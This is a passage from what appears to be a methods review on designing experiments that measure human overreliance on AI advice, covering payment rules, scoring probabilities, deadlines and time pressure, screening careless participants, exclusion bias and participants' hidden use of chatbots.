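A random draw is especially useful when participants answer both before and after seeing the advice. If only the final answer earns money, a participant can click anything the first time and wait for the advice. These careless first answers inflate the switch rate, so the advice seems to change more minds than it did. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, avoided this in an experiment with 120 medical students by having a computer randomly choose whether the first or second answers determined pay.

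### Penalties

A penalty may just be the same pay described differently. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) describes an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents for every wrong decision. A participant with 14 right decisions leaves with $7, the same as if the researcher had paid 50 cents per right decision. People may still try harder to avoid losing money than to gain it, as prospect theory predicts. Kaur and colleagues mention this as a possible justification for penalties, but also warn that large penalties could discourage people from taking part.

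Penalties matter more when participants can decline to answer. If a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β and declining pays nothing, answering is worthwhile on average only when the chance of being right exceeds β/(γ + β). One study in the review paid 5 cents for a right prediction and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. If participants could decline under those terms, it would be worthwhile for them to answer whenever they were more than 29% confident. A 15-cent penalty would raise that cutoff to 75%.

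Gains and losses were equal in the film experiments, so the cutoff was 50%. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the stakes before every question, people with access to the AI declined 8% of the questions, compared with 2% without stakes. People without the AI declined 41% with the reminders and 32% without stakes. Someone who declines a question neither follows the advice nor gives a different answer, so a researcher has to decide beforehand how to count declined questions.

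The medical students in the experiment by Wang and colleagues chose one or two medicines for each of 20 exam cases, knowing that only one was correct. They then saw a suggestion from ChatGPT and could revise their choice. One group earned 3 yuan per case whatever they chose. Another earned 2 yuan for choosing one medicine and 4 for choosing two. A third earned 6 yuan for the correct medicine alone, 4.5 for the correct one plus a wrong one, 1.5 for a single wrong one and nothing for two wrong ones.

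| Pay rule | Chose two medicines, before and after advice | Included the correct medicine, before and after advice | Changed their choice to fit the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 24% → 16% | 56% → 77% | 49% |
| More for two medicines | 58% → 43% | 67% → 83% | 47% |
| Accuracy, with deductions | 26% → 10% | 66% → 78% | 48% |

The pay rule had a large effect on how many medicines students chose but almost none on how often they adopted the advice. Students whose first choice left out the AI's suggestion went on to include it about 91% of the time, which left little room for an effect on adoption. Every group's choices also determined a donation to a children's charity, so even the flat-pay group had some reason to be accurate. Wang and colleagues' adoption rates combine right and wrong advice, so they cannot show whether the pay rule changed overreliance.

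### Paying for honest probabilities

Instead of a yes or no, a researcher can ask for a probability, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. The usual way to score such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability x and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score, as given in *Probability Contracts* (2026), is

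q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

Participants cannot affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when x equals q, so they do best by stating the probability they actually believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Suppose the bonus is 10 cents times one minus the Brier score, and a participant thinks repayment is 70% likely. The participant can expect to earn 7.9 cents by stating 70% and 7 cents by claiming to be certain. If the researcher used the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome instead of squaring it, stating 70% would earn an expected 5.8 cents, while claiming certainty would still earn 7. That rule would pay people to exaggerate, and their answers would look overconfident even if their beliefs were not.

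When participants answer with probabilities, researchers can see that wrong advice moved someone from 20% to 45%, a change that a yes-or-no answer would miss. But the financial reward for careful work is small. A participant who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 and, under the rule above, earns 7.5 of the possible 10 cents. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the best of five groups averaged 0.173. Improving from 0.25 to 0.173 would earn a participant less than one extra cent per case. Researchers can fix this by paying more for each point of improvement and lowering the starting amount. Honest answers remain optimal as long as bonuses never hit a floor of zero.

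A better Brier score also does not guarantee a better decision. If an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying and the bank lends at anything above 50%, an estimate of 48% scores better on average than one of 75% but leads to the wrong decision. A study of overreliance that collects probability estimates therefore needs a cutoff, chosen in advance, for what counts as following the aid.

### Paying people to solve cases alone

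Paying extra for independent work would seem to be the most direct way to discourage copying. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people from Prolific, split into three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed each photograph with the AI's answer, the AI's confidence and any bonus on offer. Participants could accept the answer or choose to classify the photograph themselves on a second screen, which showed the 16 categories and no advice.

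Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. The baseline group earned 6 pence for any right answer. The static-bonus group earned 3 pence for any right answer, plus 3 pence if they had solved the case alone. The dynamic-bonus group earned 3 pence for any right answer, plus 6 pence if they had solved the case alone and it was in the half of the photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

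| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the case | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| Chose to solve the case but gave the AI's answer | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.318 |
| Accuracy | 0.643 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Holstein and colleagues define reliance as accepting the AI's answer without trying to solve the case. By that measure, both bonuses cut reliance by more than half. But many of the supposedly independent answers matched the AI's. Participants could remember the AI's answer, choose to solve the case, click the matching category and collect 6 pence instead of 3. Some wrote that they did this when they already agreed with the AI.

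People who work honestly will often agree with an AI that is right, so not every match is a copy. But on the ten photographs that people usually find hard and the AI got right, the static-bonus group accepted only 30% of the AI's answers and still got 84% right, which would be very unlikely without copying.

Under the static bonus, measured reliance fell by 37.5 points, but total agreement with the AI, open and disguised, fell much less. It fell from 68% to 58% if the matching rates are shares of all photographs, or from 59% to 52% if they are shares of only the photographs that people chose to solve. In the baseline group, accepting the AI's answer was the quickest way to follow it. Under the static bonus, accepting cost people 3 pence whenever the AI was right, so they followed it by choosing to solve the photograph and then submitting the AI's answer, which the reliance measure didn't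 count.

The size of the bonus probably contributed. Holstein and colleagues had assumed that someone working alone would take 20 seconds per photograph, finish 15 and get half of them right, while someone who accepted every AI answer would finish all 30 and also get half right. Under those assumptions, doubling the pay for independent answers meant that both strategies would earn 45 pence. But the static-bonus group spent only about 11 seconds per photograph, even though they chose to solve most of them themselves, so the bonus was far too generous.

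The dynamic bonus group did better on the ten photographs that mattered most, those where the AI was wrong and people usually do well. Participants in this group accepted 13% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 22% in the baseline group, and were right 57% of the time instead of 50%. They also reported a higher mental workload and completed fewer photographs.

The differences in overall accuracy are much less certain than the paper's very small p-values imply. They are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be far from significant with 60 people per group. The test appears to have treated participants' statistical weights as thousands of extra observations. The drop in measured reliance is large enough to be credible despite this problem, although the weighting exaggerates its size. The unweighted average across the three types of photograph is 48% for the baseline,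 21% for the static bonus and 33% for the dynamic bonus.

A researcher who wants to reward independent work should collect the participant's answer before showing the advice, which makes this kind of copying impossible. Kaur and colleagues discuss another option, a higher bonus for right answers on the cases the AI gets wrong. Such a bonus can easily be too large. If a right answer normally earns 5 cents but earns 20 cents when the AI is wrong, then on a yes-or-no question participants earn more on average by rejecting any advice that is less than 80% likely to be right. They would reject a lot of good advice. Kaur and colleagues decided against such a bonus for a trip-planning study because it would encourage the behavior the researchers wanted to measure.

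### Choosing a rule and checking that people understand it

For most experiments on overreliance, the safest choice is to pay a fixed amount for each right final answer, or to pay for randomly drawn answers, with first answers included in the draw if participants give two per question. Probability scoring suits studies of how far advice shifts people's beliefs. Paying for independence makes sense when the researcher wants to test the bonus itself.

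Hullman and colleagues recommend judging participants by the same rule that determines their pay, whatever that rule is. In another version of their flight example, booking a punctual flight earns 50 cents and booking a delayed one costs $1, while turning down a punctual flight costs 50 cents and turning down a delayed one earns 80 cents. People should therefore turn down a flight whenever the chance of a delay is above about 36%. If the aid predicts a punctual flight and is 60% likely to be right, the chance of a delay is 40%, so they should still turn it down. A researcher who counted only whether people agreed with correct predictions would call that underreliance.

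Hullman and colleagues also suggest simulating an ideal participant before running the study. It makes sense to simulate lazy participants too. A short program can calculate what people would earn by always copying the aid, always rejecting it, guessing, or working alone with the accuracy seen in a pilot. If copying pays as well as careful checking, the rule needs to change. Such a simulation would have revealed the threshold problem. It would also have revealed the loophole in the static bonus if it had included participants who chose to solve and then copied the aid.

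Participants also have to understand the rule. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies in which researchers claimed to have found flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition. The missing information was not always about pay, but someone who misunderstands the pay rule can look biased while sensibly pursuing the wrong goal.

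Instructions can state simple rules in full. For probability scoring, many researchers explain what the rule means for participants instead of giving the formula. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants read that honest estimates were in their best interest and that they could see the exact payout rule at the end. Participants don't have to work through the formula this way, but they have to trust the researcher's explanation. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), who also used Brier scoring, explained the incentive in a tutorial and asked about it in their comprehension test.

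A good test question asks what a particular result would earn. *Confirmation bias* (2025) offered some participants £6 if an AI assistant that imitated their methods became at least 10% more accurate, then asked what would happen if it did. The correct answer depended on whether the participant's group knew about the bonus. The question should not reveal a profitable shortcut, for example by using the earnings of someone who always agrees with the aid.

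Holstein and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their comprehension check twice. This removes confused participants, but a complicated pay rule may exclude more people than a simple one, which would make the groups less comparable. Researchers should therefore report how many people failed under each rule. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Mechanical Turk workers could earn an extra 50 cents for answering the comprehension question correctly, which gave them a reason to read the instructions before the paid decisions began.

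## Setting deadlines and payment per task

Participants who know what a right answer earns still have to decide how long to spend on it. Many researchers pay a fixed amount for a fixed number of cases, so participants who work faster earn more per hour. For them, this works like a piece rate, a fixed payment per task completed.

### What a saved second is worth

Suppose a study pays $2 for 30 cases, each with a recommendation from an AI. A participant who checks every recommendation takes 20 seconds per case, finishes in 10 minutes and earns $12 an hour. One who follows the recommendations without checking takes 6 seconds per case, finishes in 3 minutes and earns $40 an hour.

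Following the aid saves 14 seconds per case. If the participant could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, those seconds are worth about 4.7 cents, which is the effort cost in the acceptance formula if time is the only cost. If checking raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, it produces one more right answer in every ten cases, so a bonus below about 47 cents per correct answer does not repay the time. In general:

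smallest bonus = (hourly value of time × seconds saved) ÷ (3,600 × gain in accuracy)

With a more typical bonus of 10 cents per right answer, a careful participant would get three more answers right over the whole study and earn an extra 30 cents. The extra care would take seven minutes, so it would pay about $2.60 an hour.

The smallest bonus depends on what else the participant could be doing. It falls to 23 cents if the alternative pays $6 an hour, and rises to $1.56 if another study is waiting that also pays $40 an hour for clicking through. Even without a deadline, every extra minute costs the participant money. *Becoming the Super Turker* (2020), a paper on raising crowdworkers' wages, cites a 1996 article by John Payne, James Bettman and Mary Frances Luce that calls this "opportunity-cost time pressure."

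At the £9 an hour that Prolific recommends, a second of work is worth a quarter of a penny. He et al. paid 5 pence per correct loan decision, so a 10-percentage-point gain in accuracy was worth half a penny per case, enough to pay for two more seconds of work.

People don't follow this arithmetic exactly. In that experiment, participants with the language-model chat took 62 minutes on average, although they would have received the same base pay for finishing much sooner. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), small accuracy bonuses did not change crowdworkers' behavior, even after the researchers had raised them because of a similar result in a pilot. The formula can predict the direction of a payment's effect, but researchers need a pilot to measure its size.

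### Three reasons to hurry

A deadline makes slow answers worthless, or at least uncomfortable. Slow answers also take up time that participants could spend earning money or doing something else. Some people just want to finish a dull task, whatever it pays.

Without a timer, participants have no deadline, but they may still hurry to earn more for their time or to leave sooner. Hourly pay removes most of the opportunity cost of working slowly, but a bored participant can still leave sooner by clicking faster. If the session lasts 20 minutes regardless of how many cases people complete, they can't earn more or finish earlier by hurrying.

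An experiment could separate pay from boredom by giving three groups the same cases without a timer. One group would earn a piece rate of $2 for 30 cases, another would earn $12 an hour for the same number, and the last would earn $2 for ten minutes, with new cases appearing until the time ran out. If people on the piece rate followed more wrong advice than people on hourly pay, the piece rate would be the likely cause. Any further difference between hourly pay and the ten-minute session would suggest that the wish to finish also affects how often people follow wrong advice.

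No experiment on AI advice appears to have done this, or to have randomly assigned people to a piece rate or hourly pay. The photograph experiment by Holstein and colleagues comes closest. They varied the pay for an answer within a fixed five minutes, and expected participants to make between £11.40 and £13.80 an hour depending on how well and how fast they worked. In the baseline group, spending longer on one photograph left less time for the next, so on the researchers' assumptions someone who accepted every AI answer would earn twice as much as someone who worked alone. But all three groups had the same five minutes, and the schemes differed in what they paid for independent work, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the reliance was due to the value of time.

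### An early experiment with timers

Deadlines are much better studied. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked Prolific participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of logical rules linking symptoms to medicines. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for an acceptable one that treated fewer symptoms, and 0 for a wrong one.

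The aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named a symptom that supported its choice. Some participants saw this advice immediately, some had to give their own answer first, some got no advice, and some got a random mix of all three. Swaroop and colleagues define overreliance as giving the aid's answer when that answer was wrong or merely acceptable, which is broader than following wrong advice.

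Participants under time pressure saw two timers. One counted down the time left in the session. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turning orange near the end and then showing negative numbers in red. Nothing happened to participants who went over the recommended time. Everyone who got through the practice questions earned $7, and the best performer in each condition earned another $3. Because the session had a fixed length, hurrying did not raise anyone's hourly base pay, and any difference between timed and untimed participants came from the timers.

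The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among people who saw the advice immediately, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who had worked with timers kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared, so the timers also affected the untimed blocks, which makes the comparison less reliable.

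Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without them.

| Assistance | Seconds per alien, without → with timers | Overreliance, without → with timers | Average score, without → with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | – | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Advice immediately | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 |
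| Random mix | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% | 0.73 → 0.73 |

The 18-point rise among people who saw the advice immediately is good evidence that a deadline can increase overreliance. It doesn't always do so, since overreliance fell slightly in the mixed group. People also sped up more than they had to, taking 41 seconds on average when they had 60.

Following the aid more often under time pressure was partly sensible, because people without advice scored 0.51, while the aid alone would have scored 0.70. Without timers, the aid would have outscored them by only 4 points. Time pressure hardly lowered scores with the aid, and people got through nearly twice as many aliens.

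Time pressure may also change which design looks best. With timers, people who saw the advice immediately overrelied significantly more than people who answered first, but without timers, overreliance did not differ reliably between the kinds of assistance. A researcher who ran only the untimed version might conclude that asking for a first answer makes no difference. The gap between these two designs grew from 5 points without timers to 15 with them, but judging by the published standard errors, this increase could well be chance.

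The carry-over in the first experiment is a good reason to assign each participant to only one pace. Researchers often overlook such effects. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes as they keep using an aid.

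### Newer experiments

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then had unlimited time to say whether the photographs showed the same person. Next, they saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own answer without seeing the faces again.

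People changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after a 10-second look. The paper's title describes this as greater reliance, but Hua and colleagues point out that people who had less time also made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed with the system more often. Based on the published accuracies, about 63% of first answers were right after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. That means people disagreed with the system on roughly 36% and 32% of pairs, and they switched in nearly half of those cases at both time limits. Most of the extra switching therefore seems to come from worse first answers, not a greater willingness to defer.

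The effect of viewing time on overreliance is unclear. Wrong advice from the system lowered participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level when they saw a face for 2 seconds and by 31% when they saw it for 10 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with an easier set of faces, also found no significant effects.

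*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tied payment to a deadline. The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. A correct answer earned 50 cents, but for a third of the reviews only if it came within 30 seconds. Participants took about 20 seconds on those reviews, compared with 30 on the others, so they rushed more than they had to. They also used the advice less well on the timed reviews, most clearly when the AI's verdict came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. In that case, they became worse both at accepting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice.

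For another third of the reviews, a wrong answer cost participants 80 cents. They spent 40% longer on their first answer to these reviews, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. People working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right, so the task may have been too hard for extra time to help much. Every participant also experienced all three payment conditions, so habits may have carried over between them, as they did in the experiment with the aliens.

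The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others (2023) in which people answered before seeing advice. Giving people less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance. Giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

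In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a participant's estimate moved from the right side of a 25% cutoff, which matters for DNA sequencing, to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. In these cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, neither comparison is precise. Some of the changes may also have nothing to do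 with the AI, since people often give different numbers when they estimate the same image two weeks apart.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) also reported, in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, that participants relied on the AI more when it agreed with their own earlier mistake, but time pressure seemed to weaken this tendency. The 28 participants appear to be the same people in both papers, so the papers are probably not independent evidence about pathologists under time pressure.

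### Whether hurried participants are more realistic

People who use decision aids at work are often short of time. Hua and colleagues mention reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. Pathologists usually estimate tumor cells at a glance because counting them takes too long. A study without time limits may therefore understate overreliance at work. One could defend paying per task for the same reason, since it makes participants hurry.

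Crowdworkers hurry because finishing early for the same fee raises their hourly earnings, and they never hear about the cases again. Clinicians and analysts hurry mostly because of their workload. A pathologist who saves ten seconds on a slide gets to the next one sooner but remains responsible for both. Doctors paid per scan are somewhere in between, since they earn more by working faster but remain responsible for each scan.

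An experiment that pays participants per task might produce the same level of overreliance as a busy hospital and still lead researchers to choose the wrong design. Suppose an explanation takes ten seconds to read. A crowdworker who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere gives up about 3 cents in earnings every time they read it. A salaried doctor may read it on quiet days and skip it on busy ones. A test on crowdworkers could therefore make the explanation look useless even though it would help the doctor on most days.

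Countdowns on individual cases also differ from the usual time pressure in clinics, which, as Rosbach and colleagues note, comes from the number of cases. Someone with 40 slides to read by the evening can spend 20 seconds on an easy one and five minutes on a hard one. Deciding which cases deserve more time may be an important part of using an aid well, and a 10-second limit on every slide prevents it.

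An overall time limit would be closer to a real workload than a limit on each case. For example, participants could have 15 minutes for 40 cases that would take 25 minutes to check carefully. Hua and colleagues suggest testing an overall limit for face matching, and cite earlier research in which it harmed performance more than limits on each trial.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance software developers a total of either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, then calculated what share of those steps the AI had saved. The share averaged 45% with the one-hour limit and 31% with the four-hour limit. Developers given one hour also reused the AI's output directly more often, in 26% of interactions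 compared with 12%.

This shows more delegation, not more acceptance of wrong advice, and delegating work to a good tool may be sensible. The study is also weaker evidence about deadlines than it seems, because Padmakumar and colleagues took it as established that time pressure increases reliance and used the difference between the groups to argue that their new measure works. Older measures, such as the share of the code that came from the AI, did not differ significantly between the groups.

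### Setting the pace of a study

A designer can use a pilot to time a few participants on hourly pay as they check every recommendation carefully, and a few others as they just read the advice and click. The designer can then use these times and the gain in accuracy from checking to calculate the smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile for participants. If that bonus is too expensive, as 47 cents per answer often will be, the designer can reduce the reward for speed instead.

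Paying for time is the cleanest method. The designer can fix the length of the session, as Swaroop and colleagues did, and prepare enough cases that nobody runs out. Any accuracy bonus should then depend on the percentage of right answers or on one answer drawn at random, because paying for each right answer would reward speed again. But slow participants will see few wrong recommendations. At 76 seconds per alien, a person completes about 16 in 20 minutes, and only about six of those come with imperfect advice.

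If every participant has to see the same cases, the designer can top up the pay of slower ones. Haduong and Smith guaranteed $20 an hour and paid the difference to anyone who fell short. This removes the penalty for being slow, but people who click through still earn the most per hour. It also gives people a reason to leave the page open while they do something else, so the top-up needs a cap based on the pilot timings.

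A minimum viewing time limits how much time people can save by clicking through. If participants can't submit an answer for the first 15 seconds, following the aid in the original example saves only 5 seconds instead of 14, and the smallest worthwhile bonus falls from 47 cents to about 17. But participants may spend those seconds reading something else instead of looking at the case, and those who already know the answer may get annoyed. The delay also suggests to participants how long a case is supposed to take, and it makes the study less like a workplace where people can click at once.

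Slowing people down can also make them reject good advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared showing advice alongside the faces with showing it only on request or only when it contradicted a person's first answer. They concluded that delaying or withholding advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance, and they found no significant difference in overall performance. They did not test a minimum viewing time, so a designer who sets one should measure both kinds of error.

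The benefit may also be limited to certain people and cases. Swaroop and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of the timed participants who got a random mix of assistance. On hard aliens, those who overrelied most scored about 55% when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. People who overrelied less gained no clear benefit from answering first.

Researchers should publish the distribution of response times, not just the average. An average of 13 seconds could mean that everyone spent about 13 seconds on each case, or that half the participants checked for 20 seconds and the other half clicked after 6. In the second situation, the overreliance rate mixes two kinds of behavior, and a different fee could change how common each one is. The median and quartiles for each condition, shown separately for right and wrong advice, would show most of this. Plotting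 the times in case order also shows whether people sped up toward the end, although practice can cause that as well as boredom. Readers can then judge how much any rule for excluding fast responders affected the result.

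## Detecting careless participants and hidden use of other AI tools

Whatever a study's pay and pace, some participants will give answers that are just good enough to get through it, which survey researchers call satisficing. CloudResearch's *How to Identify and Handle Invalid Responses to Online Surveys* describes satisficers as skimming the questions and options until they find an acceptable answer. When an AI has already recommended an answer, they can accept it with little further reading.

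A participant who accepts every AI recommendation without reading the case has not judged the advice, but has the same 100% overreliance rate as someone who studies every case and trusts the AI completely.

### How a few careless people change the result

Suppose attentive participants follow 30% of wrong recommendations, and the other 15% of the sample accept everything. The measured overreliance rate is

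0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 100% = 40.5%.

More than a third of the measured overreliance comes from people who weren't paying attention. Other kinds of carelessness have different effects. The table assumes that each case has two possible answers and that attentive people follow 80% of correct recommendations.

| What the careless 15% do | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is careless | 30% | 80% |
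| Accept everything | 40.5% | 83% |
| Click at random | 33% | 75.5% |
| Reject everything | 25.5% | 68% |

Careless participants also make treatment effects look smaller. If 15% of participants accept everything and an explanation lowers overreliance from 30% to 20% among the rest, the measured rate falls from 40.5% to 32%, a drop of 8.5 points instead of 10.

A share of 15% is plausible. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an overreliance experiment on Mechanical Turk, participants had to choose which ingredient of a meal to replace. The researchers dropped 49 of 260 people (19%) because they chose an ingredient that wasn't on the plate on more than 55% of the questions. None of the 49 answered any question correctly. If the AI only named ingredients that were on the plate, these people were rejecting its advice, so keeping them would have made overreliance look lower.

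### Attention questions and comprehension tests

An attention question catches people who aren't reading that page. Crowdworkers who watch for these questions to protect their pay can go back to clicking through the cases afterward. In an older study, Pew Research Center found that 76% of bogus respondents passed both an attention check and a speed check. In the crowdsourced sample, the two checks removed only 7% of bogus respondents.

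Questions that don't look like tests may work better. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 Americans about things that almost certainly weren't true of them, such as having visited the International Space Station. 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions. Removing them cut the share of people who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. This is encouraging because people who say yes to everything would probably also accept every recommendation. But the four questions identify people by their yes answers, so the improvement is less surprising. Removing the same people reduced irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-written answers to an open question only from 12% to 7%.

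Pass rates also depend on how researchers present the check. YouGov's *Attention check placement and formatting* describes an experiment in which more people passed when the check came later in the survey and had no line break. Someone who fails one check may therefore have been attentive a few minutes earlier.

A comprehension test consists of questions about the task, such as whether the AI can be wrong. It catches people who misunderstood the instructions, but not those who understood them and then stopped trying. Passing also doesn't prove that a person read the instructions, because a chatbot can answer most of these questions.

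*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found a comprehension question useful in a survey about drones and privacy. Only 67% of the people suspected of using a language model answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some of the suspected users relied on a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

### Response times

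Participants who answer very quickly can't have read the case. If a case takes at least eight seconds to read, an answer after two seconds is a guess or an automatic acceptance of the AI's advice. But a minimum response time misses people who leave the page open while doing something else, and it can wrongly flag experts who see the answer at once.

Screening out people who finish quickly also misses those who consult a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users of language models took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

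### Obviously wrong advice and answers without the aid

Researchers can include a few cases with plainly absurd advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan to a rich applicant with a perfect repayment record. A participant who accepts such advice probably isn't reading. These cases look just like the rest of the experiment, so participants can't easily prepare for them.

If only careless people accept the absurd advice, and they accept all other advice too, the researcher can correct the overall result without excluding anyone. If c is the share who accept the absurd advice and m is the measured overreliance rate, the rate among attentive people is (m − c)/(1 − c). In the first example, that is (40.5% − 15%)/85%, or 30%.

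Excluding everyone who fails this check is riskier, because some attentive people trust the aid enough to follow even absurd advice. Suppose a tenth of the attentive participants do so, and these participants also follow 60% of the ordinary wrong recommendations. If the researcher drops them along with the careless people, the measured rate falls to about 27%, which is too low. Absurd advice may also make people more suspicious of the aid on later cases, so the check is safest near the end.

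Cases without advice show whether a participant can and will do the task. On ten yes-or-no cases, someone who clicks at random gets six or fewer right 83% of the time, while someone with 85% accuracy does so 5% of the time. This check works badly on harder tasks, because people with 60% accuracy, like those who judged loan applications without the aid, get six or fewer right 62% of the time.

Researchers can also use unaided cases to distinguish people who never try from people who stop trying when advice appears. The second group's behavior is what an overreliance experiment should measure, though it may be careless in a sense.

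### How exclusions can create an effect

Most of these checks can bias a comparison if they come after participants have started using different versions of the aid. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their estimates of effects by selecting participants based on things the treatment may have changed.

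Suppose one group of 100 people sees advice alone and another group of 100 sees advice with an explanation that has no effect on reliance. Each group has 15 careless people who accept every recommendation and 85 attentive people who follow 30% of wrong recommendations. The researcher excludes anyone who averages less than five seconds per case. This removes all 15 careless people from the first group. It removes only five from the second, because the explanation makes the page longer and scrolling to the button takes more time.

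| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance before exclusions | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Careless people excluded | 15 | 5 |
| Overreliance after exclusions | 30% | 37.4% |

The researcher would conclude that explanations increase overreliance by 7 points, when the entire difference comes from the exclusion rule.

*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* explains that bias can also arise if the outcome affects attention. A participant who has accepted 20 recommendations in a row may have stopped reading by the time the attention question appears. Excluding that person would then remove someone who failed the check because of overreliance.

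Researchers can avoid this bias by measuring attention before the groups see anything different. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, suggest giving everyone the same short passage before the experiment, followed by factual questions about it. Across five studies in the preprint of their paper, treatment effects were stronger among people who did better on these questions. In a loan experiment, everyone could first read a practice application and answer questions about the applicant's income and debts. The researcher could then compare attentive people across the groups, and also report the result for all participants.

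### When participants bring their own AI

A participant who secretly consults a chatbot brings a second aid into the experiment. If the chatbot is good at the task, overreliance on the aid being studied will look too low. Suppose nine in ten participants follow 30% of the aid's wrong recommendations, while the other tenth check with a chatbot and follow only 10%. The measured rate is 28%. If the chatbot instead tends to make the same mistakes as the aid, and the participants who use it follow 80% of the wrong recommendations, the measured rate is 35%.

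Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied openly provided second opinions in *Does More Advice Help?*. When people always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they relied less on the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask another person, overreliance sometimes fell without people rejecting more correct advice. Hidden chatbot use resembles this second arrangement because participants choose when to ask.

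Chatbots can also distort the comparison group's results, because people who work without the aid have more reason to look for help elsewhere. If a tenth of them use a chatbot and raise their accuracy from 60% to 90%, the group's average rises from 60% to 63%, and the benefit of the aid under study is underestimated by 3 points.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first well-known estimate of how many crowdworkers use language models, and it was high. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize medical abstracts. Using a program trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries, they estimated that workers had used language models for 33% to 46% of the summaries. But they had only 46 summaries, and they had chosen the task partly because it was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Most overreliance experiments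 ask participants to click on an answer, so participants have less writing they could give to a chatbot.

Later estimates vary widely:

| Study | What the researchers examined | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific, 2025 | 8% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 people on Mechanical Turk, 2025 | 84% of people |
| Asher and colleagues | 928 people on Prolific, 2025 | about 9% of people |
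| Sehgal and colleagues | 712,930 Prolific submissions, 2022–2026 | 1% of submissions |

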